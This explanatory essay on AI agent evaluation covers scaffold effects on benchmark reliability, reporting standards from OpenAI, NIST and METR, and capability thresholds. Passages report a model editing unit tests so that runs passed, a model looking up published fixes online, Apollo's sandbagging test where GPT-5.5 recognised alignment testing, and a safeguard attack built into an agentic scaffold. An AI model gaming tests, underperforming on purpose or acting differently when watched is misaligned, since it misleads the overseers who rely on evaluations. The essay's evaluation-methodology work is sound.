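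The variance for scaffolds, $\sigma_C^2$, doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose model A scores 50% and model B scores 40%. A scaffold that adds 10 points to each leaves A ahead by the same margin, but one that adds 5 points to A and 25 to B puts B ahead, 65% to 55%. Only the unequal part of a scaffold's effect can change the order, and that part is measured by $\sigma_{MC}^2$.

This holds only if the tester runs every model in the same scaffolds. If A runs only in a poor scaffold and B only in a good one, a benefit that the good scaffold would give any model looks like superior ability in B. Published leaderboards often have this problem because developers submit their own systems.

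### Reliable for systems, less so for models

Someone choosing a product doesn't need to separate the model from the scaffold. For that purpose, a scaffold's strengths and its fit with the model are real advantages, so Hardy and colleagues count them as part of what the test should detect:

$$E\rho_{MC}^2 = \frac{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_C^2 + \sigma_{MC}^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_C^2 + \sigma_{MC}^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{MT}^2 + \sigma_{CT}^2 + \sigma_e^2}{n_T}}$$

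If the example also includes invented variances of 0.5 for scaffolds and 1 for scaffold–task combinations, the reliability with 50 tasks is 0.95. The same benchmark can therefore rank complete systems very well but rank the models inside them rather badly.

Hardy and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Across the nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems and between 0.148 and 0.841 for models. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise model reliability by less than 0.10. Online-Mind2Web, which had the lowest model reliability, already has 300 tasks, and unlimited more would raise its figure only from 0.148 to 0.153. This limit implies that the variation from combining models with scaffolds, after averaging over the scaffolds tested, is more than five times the variation between models.

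They also calculated inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how closely the results from two scaffolds agree when the same models attempt the same tasks. It was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, where the two scaffolds process web pages quite differently.

The pooled data do not show whether models or scaffolds matter more in general. Hardy and colleagues put the probability that models vary more than scaffolds at about 50%. For individual tasks, the evidence leans towards scaffolds, with an 84% probability that changing the scaffold has more effect than changing the model on which tasks are easier or harder for a system. Two scaffolds can have the same overall score but solve rather different tasks.

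These estimates are uncertain because the data have large gaps. The 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability runs from 0.004 to 0.577 on Online-Mind2Web and from 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard. USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, has results for only 14 of the 26 possible combinations of 13 models and two scaffolds, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, only two of the 24 models did. One or two models provide little evidence about whether two scaffolds rank models alike, so the estimates for these two benchmarks depend heavily on the statistical assumptions.

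The formula treats scaffolds as random draws from a larger population, but Kapoor and colleagues picked them, often to contrast a specialised scaffold with a general one. Such contrasts probably make scaffolds look more influential than a choice between two good commercial products would. Counting reasoning efforts as separate models, by contrast, attributes to the model some variation that comes from a setting the user can change.

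The wide gap between the two kinds of reliability seems likely to hold despite these objections, because there are fewer ways for a system ranking to be wrong. The exact figure for any one benchmark may not hold.

### More benchmarks instead of more tasks

Testing on more benchmarks helps, as does testing more scaffolds. A model may do well on web tasks and badly on scientific programming, and evaluators won't discover that by adding hundreds more web tasks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a single benchmark ranks models with a reliability of about 0.44 across diverse agentic tasks. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise it to 0.75.

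Running the full set of nine benchmarks cost over $47,000. A balanced selection of tasks would give about the same reliability for roughly $19,000. A tester who accepted a reliability of 0.71 would need only about 14 tasks per benchmark, which would cost $8,144. These figures are projections from the fitted variances, but the researchers checked them by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of tasks from the data.

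They also tested whether their estimates of model ability predict model rankings on four benchmarks they had not used in the fitting, including Terminal-Bench 2.0 and τ²-bench. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. Tau averaged 0.79 for the adjusted estimates and 0.46 for a simple average of benchmark scores. The adjusted estimates did better on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models, and their uncertainty intervals are very wide.

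### Do better models need less scaffolding?

Some people expect the tools and prompts around a model to affect its score less as models improve. They argue that a weak model needs a tool that blocks syntax errors and a prompt that explains how to plan, while a strong model avoids the errors and makes its own plan. ARC Prize similarly believes that a truly general system should succeed with the minimal interface.

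Astra's results partly support this. From low effort upwards, the gap between its scores on the two scaffolds shrank at every step, from 80.5 points to 35.9, although it was 61.5 with no reasoning. However, the Provider Adapter scores were close to 100% at every effort setting, so the gap had to shrink as the Standard scores rose. Astra also outperformed Sol by 55 points when both used the Standard harness.

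A comparison between the two models suggests the opposite. Retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games by 25 points. The Provider Adapter, which uses the same two features, raised the stronger Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort. These two results don't establish a trend, because the sets of games differ and a weak model has less to gain from remembering bad ideas. But they do show that scaffolds still mattered for one of the strongest models available in September 2026.

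How much of a score belongs to the model probably depends on what the scaffold supplies. Much of what people used to write into scaffolds was knowledge of how to do the task, and a better model can often supply that itself. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a scaffold called PRO-LONG, which let it run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route-finding program during the run, then added others for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. A human engineer might otherwise have put these programs in the scaffold. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

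Even a very capable model relies on the scaffold to store what it will need in later calls. A better model can write better notes, as Astra did with a compact shorthand for positions, rules and planned moves, but it still can't use reasoning that the scaffold has deleted.

Rankings of models may not become more trustworthy even if newer models depend less on the scaffold, because the leading models may also become more alike. Suppose that in the worked example, the next generation depends half as much on the scaffold, so that $\sigma_{MC}^2$ falls from 0.5 to 0.25. If $\sigma_M^2$ also falls from 1 to 0.5, the reliability with 50 tasks and one scaffold is 0.60, slightly lower than the original 0.63. Scaffolds would affect the scores less, but they would affect the order just as much because the variance between models would have halved too. Hardy and colleagues recommend recalculating reliability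 whenever the set of competing models changes.

### Models trained for one scaffold

Developers increasingly design the model and the scaffold together, rather than as separate parts that a tester can combine at will. For example, OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation history, and with summaries when the history gets too long. It deploys them the same way in ChatGPT and Codex.

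A scaffold that deletes the reasoning therefore puts such a model in a situation it wasn't trained for. Part of Astra's 36-point gap may exist because memory would help any model. Another part may come from habits Astra learned in training, such as relying on earlier reasoning instead of writing everything in its notes. A model trained with short visible notes might lose much less in the Standard harness. ARC Prize's results can't separate the two explanations, because they don't include a version of Astra trained that way.

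OpenAI concludes that testers should rely on evaluations run with its recommended settings. This advice, like its request that outside testers use Codex, makes sense for predicting how a model will perform in OpenAI's own products. But such evaluations don't establish how one developer's model compares with another's.

An invented example shows the difficulty. Two developers each train a model in their own scaffold, and a tester tries both models in both scaffolds as well as in a neutral one:

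| | Developer A's scaffold | Developer B's scaffold | Neutral scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 65% |
| Model B | 62% | 78% | 70% |

Model A scores higher, 80% to 78%, when each model runs in its own developer's scaffold. Model B scores higher in the neutral scaffold. Both models average 70% across the two developers' scaffolds. All three results are correct. The first compares two products, the second compares how well the models perform in an unfamiliar scaffold, and the third gives equal weight to combinations that few customers would buy.

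In Hardy and colleagues' terms, joint training increases $\sigma_{MC}^2$, because each model gains most from one scaffold. Model rankings then become less reliable even as every product improves. If developers publish only results from their own scaffolds, each model has results with only one scaffold, and no statistical method can determine how much of its lead it would keep with another.

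## What a report must specify

A tester who can run only one or two scaffolds has to know what the score is meant to show before choosing them. OpenAI built its May 2026 guide for outside testers around this point, sorting testers' claims into three kinds and recommending a set-up for each. Those testers examine OpenAI's models, among others, so OpenAI benefits if they adopt rules that suit its models.

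### Fitting the set-up to the claim

The simplest claim is that a system can do something, such as find its way through a company's network. Testing this claim requires strong elicitation, which means using prompts, scaffold, tools and budget to draw out the best performance the model can give. OpenAI's standard is the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably use. A high score shows that the system has the ability. A low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because a better scaffold or a larger budget might have raised the score. If performance was still rising at the largest budget, OpenAI wants the tester to call the score a lower bound. The result also doesn't show how well people will do with the default settings.

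A claim that one system outperforms another needs a controlled comparison, in which the tester gives both systems the same tasks, scoring, budget and scaffold or fixed set of scaffolds. OpenAI gives the example of METR, which uses one task suite and a small set of reusable scaffolds for all the time horizons it reports together. When METR expanded the suite and changed evaluation frameworks, it announced the change and retested models. A controlled comparison doesn't show the most that either system can do, and the system that scores higher might score lower than the other with a different scaffold.

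For coding tests, OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex CLI as the shared scaffold. Anyone can inspect it, but it is likely to suit OpenAI's models unusually well, so testers comparing those models with another company's should add at least one scaffold from a different developer.

The remaining kind of claim is that safeguards, such as filters and monitors, withstand attack. To test this, the tester needs a scaffold that helps the attacker. UK AISI's experts found an attack on GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had given them. They then used Codex to build a scaffold that applied the attack throughout long agentic runs. A tester who only typed prompts could have missed how much harm the attack allowed. OpenAI also warns of the opposite mistake, exaggerating the danger by giving the imagined attacker an unrealistically large budget. Even a well-designed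 test covers only attackers with about the resources the tester assumed, and it doesn't measure what the model could do with the safeguards removed.

OpenAI's scheme leaves open how outsiders should test a model's tendency to misbehave, and it has no separate category for reliability claims. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment on draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient as an objective. A claim about reliability needs a figure such as pass^k, and the tester has to plan enough runs per task to estimate it.

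### "Model X scores 62%"

Suppose a developer announces that Model X scores 62% on a benchmark of software repairs. The table shows this invented result in full and lists a mistake that each field helps readers avoid.

| Field | What the tester reports | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | X, version of 3 June, high reasoning effort | An older version, or the same one at low effort, would do as well |
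| Scaffold | Scaffold F, version 1.4, with compaction | X would score 62% in any software |
| Tools | Terminal and file editor | X could make these repairs in a plain chat window |
| Network access | Blocked, except for calls to the model | The system may have looked up the published fixes |
| Safeguards | Developer's cyber filter on; it stopped 80 runs, which count as failures | Every failure shows a lack of skill |
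| Budget | 5 million tokens and 2 hours per run; the score was 58% with half the tokens | 62% is the most X can do |
| Runs | 5 per task, fixed in advance; 1,000 in total | 62% is the best of several tries |
| Task set | All 200 security repairs in benchmark P, version 2.1 | The score is comparable with scores on version 2.0 |
| Grader | Hidden unit tests; two engineers read 100 of the runs | The tester accepted X's own claims of success |
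| Exclusions | No tasks dropped; 6 passes changed to failures because X had edited the tests | The tester removed the hardest tasks |
| Cost | $1,800 in model fees, or $2.90 per success | A cheaper system with a lower score is a worse buy |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval from 56% to 68%, calculated by task | A rival that scores 60% is worse |

Percentages reported without their test conditions mislead most easily in comparisons. If Model Y's developer advertises 66%, the two percentages suggest that Y is better at repairs, even though Y's score comes from version 2.0 of the benchmark, in its developer's own scaffold, with 50 million tokens per run. Readers who have the full reports can see these conditions and know that the scores don't establish which model is better.

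Unlike the score alone, the full report also shows that the tester blocked the network, so X can't have found the fixes online during the run, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in Cursor's audit. The table doesn't rule out that X remembered some of the fixes from training.

Suppose the developer has promised extra security for any model able to make 65% of these repairs. X's score is below 65%, but the full report doesn't show that X falls short, because the interval includes 65%, the score was still rising with the budget, and the filter stopped 80 runs. Excluding those runs, the score would be 620 out of 920, or 67%. If X had succeeded in all 80, the score would be 70%.

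### Fields that need some care

Testers can miscalculate the uncertainty they report. If they treat the 1,000 runs as independent, they get a margin of error of only 3 points. But the five runs of each task tend to succeed or fail together, so the number of tasks matters more than the number of runs. With a plausible spread of difficulty across the 200 tasks, the margin is about 6 points.

In its report AI 800-3, NIST recommends a more elaborate method, the generalized linear mixed model. Hardy and colleagues' equation for the log-odds of success is a model of this type. Using data from 22 language models, NIST found that this method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But all three benchmarks were question-answer tests, so the result doesn't show how well the method works with scaffolds and long runs.

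Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents a tester from repeating the test until the result looks right. METR's example protocol for testing dangerous autonomous abilities instead lets a developer add rounds of runs. A developer who needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold may continue until the whole confidence interval is below it, but must correct for early stopping. Without the correction, each extra check of the results makes it more likely that the developer will stop on a result that is low by chance.

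Cost matters for judging danger as well as value. If a run costs $c$ on average and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost of a success is

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

For Model X this is $1.80 / 0.62 \approx \$2.90$. A system that breaks into a simulated network in only 2% of runs can still be dangerous, because at $5 a run each success costs about $250, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI recommends reporting cost per success where testers can measure success over repeated attempts. The figure is an average over all the tasks, though, and retrying won't help on a task the system can't do.

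A report should list every run that the tester discarded or regraded and give the reason, which is usually reward hacking. NIST suggests reviewing transcripts for cheating, with AI tools to help human reviewers, and stating clear rules in the task prompt. It also recommends that each benchmark have standard expectations about what agents may do. Otherwise, one tester may count a web search as legitimate research and another as cheating.

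A model can also distort a result by sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The organisation Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for this in a situation where the model understood that high scores might block its release or lead its developer to remove some of its abilities. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 still answered nearly everything correctly, but in 52% of the samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the comparison samples. A reader needs both findings, because the high scores are weaker evidence of what the model would do if it believed that nobody was testing it.

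### What existing guidance asks for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced NIST AI 800-2, the draft that the Princeton-hosted comment addresses. NIST released this initial public draft in January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. Its voluntary practices range from setting objectives and choosing benchmarks to analysing and reporting the results. They cover AI agent systems as well as language models, although the draft's title mentions only language models.

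NIST's draft is unusually influential for an unfinished document. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based much of its guide on the draft and links to it. The guide doesn't cover agentic evaluations, for which the Network refers testers to NIST's draft, METR's protocol and Zhu and colleagues' checklist, among other works.

NIST has since begun separate work on the related question of uplift, which is the extent to which an AI system improves what people can do, compared with, say, an internet search. It opened a second draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment in November. A score for an agent working alone can't establish uplift, because the people's own skill affects the result.

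METR's protocol mainly covers procedure. The tester improves the prompts and scaffold and fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a particular purpose) on a set of development tasks, then measures performance on separate test tasks. The token budget should be worth at least twice what a person would charge for the task. Someone then reads every run that didn't get full marks to check whether a faulty task or a bug in the scaffold caused the failure. The tester also checks the pattern of results, because a system that does badly on short tasks but well on month-long ones has probably been held back by something other than its ability.

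Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Network's summary of the relevant appendix, the Code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result reflects the ability being tested and not a fault in the test, and external validity if that result carries over to real conditions. It is reproducible if another team can repeat it and get much the same result.

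For an agentic evaluation, these properties require the report to include most of the fields in the table. Another team can't repeat the test on Model X without knowing the scaffold version, token limit and filter settings. Even with these details, the team may not be able to repeat it if the provider has replaced the model's weights under the same name. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers do this. External validity depends on whether the tools and safeguards in the test match those that users will have.

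OpenAI's list of what to report is the closest match to the table. It includes the claim, the tasks, the reasoning setting, tools, scaffold, safeguards, budget, elicitation methods and validity checks. It doesn't include statistical uncertainty, which Zhu and colleagues' checklist requires. OpenAI's list also allows omissions for security or confidentiality, which is reasonable when a full description of the tasks would help an attacker, but readers then have to trust whoever saw the details.

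Some of those readers will have no technical training. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a response to the draft, points out that evaluation results increasingly influence regulatory compliance and insurance. If a report doesn't mention network access, an insurer is unlikely to guess that it could change the score by 14 points, as it did for Opus 4.8. Test developers could also improve their reporting, since Zhu and colleagues found reporting problems in all ten agentic benchmarks they checked.

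### A standard scaffold or the best one?

Of the items a report must specify, testers disagree most about the scaffold. A standard scaffold makes models easier to compare but may understate what some of them can do, as the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 showed. Using the best available scaffold for each model gives scores closer to what the models can do, but some of the difference between models' scores may reflect how much work went into each scaffold.

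The Network resolves part of this by separating how a system produces its output from how testers judge it. Testers should always apply the same scoring criteria and graders to every model. How much they standardise prompts and settings should depend on what they want to learn, because they learn little about what a model could do with a suitable prompt if they test it with one that works badly.

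A developer who wants to advertise a model will look hard for the best scaffold, but has a reason to stop looking early if a high score would trigger expensive safety measures. METR's protocol points out that a developer could produce a misleadingly low score without seeing the test tasks, because a model trained as a chat assistant does badly at long autonomous tasks unless it is elicited well. This is less true of current models, which developers train to act as agents, but a poor scaffold or a small budget still makes scores misleadingly low. A standard scaffold at least prevents developers from adjusting their effort to get the score they want.

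The best scaffold also changes over time. METR considers elicitation sufficient if another team could not rapidly and predictably improve the score. This is a sensible test, but nobody can be certain that an evaluation passes it, and a newly published technique can change the answer. OpenAI concedes that building a special scaffold for every task and system is currently impractical.

One compromise is to run every model in each of a fixed set of standard scaffolds, which testers choose in advance so that each model has at least one that suits it reasonably well. Each model's highest score estimates its capability, and its average across the set allows a comparison that depends less on any one scaffold. A set for comparing OpenAI and Anthropic models, for example, might contain each company's own coding agent and a simple ReAct loop.

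Testing a model in three scaffolds instead of one roughly triples the bill. Picking the highest score also biases the result upward. Suppose a model's true success rate is 60% in each of five scaffolds, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 3 points. The highest of the five scores will average about 63.5%, because the tester is picking the luckiest one. METR's separation of development tasks from test tasks removes this bias. The tester picks the scaffold using the development tasks and reports its score on the test tasks, which the earlier luck doesn't affect.

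A fixed set of scaffolds seems the best option for most published comparisons, provided the testers publish every score and not only each model's highest. People will still argue about which scaffolds belong in the set, and a developer whose product is missing will complain that the test understates its model's ability. For a safety decision, a fixed set is only a starting point, because an attacker can use a scaffold outside the set.

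### Thresholds for models, evidence about systems

Safety rules usually apply to the model. Under METR's protocol, for example, test scores determine whether a developer can safely keep a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), use the model internally, release it or train a more powerful successor. But the scores come from systems that include more than the model. NIST (2026) also distinguishes the two, and counts the scaffolding software as part of an AI agent system.

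A threshold for a model therefore has to refer, at least implicitly, to every system that people might build from it. Let $K_t$ be the set of scaffolds, tools and budgets that somebody could plausibly give model $M$ at time $t$. The relevant capability is

$$\text{cap}_t(M) = \max_{(C,U,B)\,\in\,K_t} \text{score}(M,C,U,B)$$

This is the highest score that any of those systems would get. A tester tries only a few of those systems. If one exceeds the threshold, the model does too, apart from sampling error and grading mistakes. If none does, the model may still exceed it in a system that the tester didn't build.

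$K_t$ grows as people invent scaffolds and computing gets cheaper, so the maximum can rise while the model stays the same. This happened when GPT-4 Turbo was run with SWE-agent.

METR's protocol makes it possible to calculate what such a change could do to a safety decision. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 covers 4 to 16 minutes, and each further level is four times as long, up to 256 hours at the top of level 6. If $s_\ell$ is the average success rate at level $\ell$, the overall score in hours is

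$$H = \frac{4^{L}}{60}, \qquad L = \sum_{\ell=0}^{6} s_\ell$$

Suppose a model succeeds on 100%, 90%, 60%, 30% and 10% of tasks at the first five levels and on none above. Then $L = 2.9$ and $H$ is about 56 minutes. METR considered a score below one hour a very conservative sign that a model was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, meaning a risk of more than 0.1%. After the model's release, a new scaffold raises success by 10 percentage points at each of levels 1, 2 and 3. This raises $L$ to 3.2 and $H$ to 84 minutes, which is above the one-hour threshold. The strongest current models are far above one hour, but the same thing can happen at any threshold.

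To allow for this, METR adds a margin to the measured score before comparing it with the threshold. The developer sets the margin by estimating how much the score might rise with several more months of elicitation. In the example, a margin of 50% would have put the model at about 84 minutes before release. It is hard to know how large the margin should be. METR regards a month of unsuccessful attempts to improve the score as moderately good evidence that nobody else will get huge gains without a large effort. But it cautions that the team may have missed a simple trick, and that general progress with agents may later make the improvement easy.

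It seems better for regulators to set thresholds for models than for systems, and to define each threshold by the strongest credible system that can be built on the model within a stated budget. The developer would repeat the test on a fixed schedule, or when a much better scaffold appears. Thresholds for systems would match the evidence better, but a developer that sells access to a model doesn't control every scaffold its customers build, and a rule for the developer's own product wouldn't cover its customers' systems.

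The rules for repeating the test should be public beforehand. METR warns that a developer who revises an evaluation because a model crossed a threshold may face intense pressure to design the new one to produce a convenient result.

Retesting is most useful while the developer still controls access and can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model if the new score is too high. Once anyone can download the weights, the developer can do neither, so the margin set before release has to cover both later scaffolds and any fine-tuning by other people.
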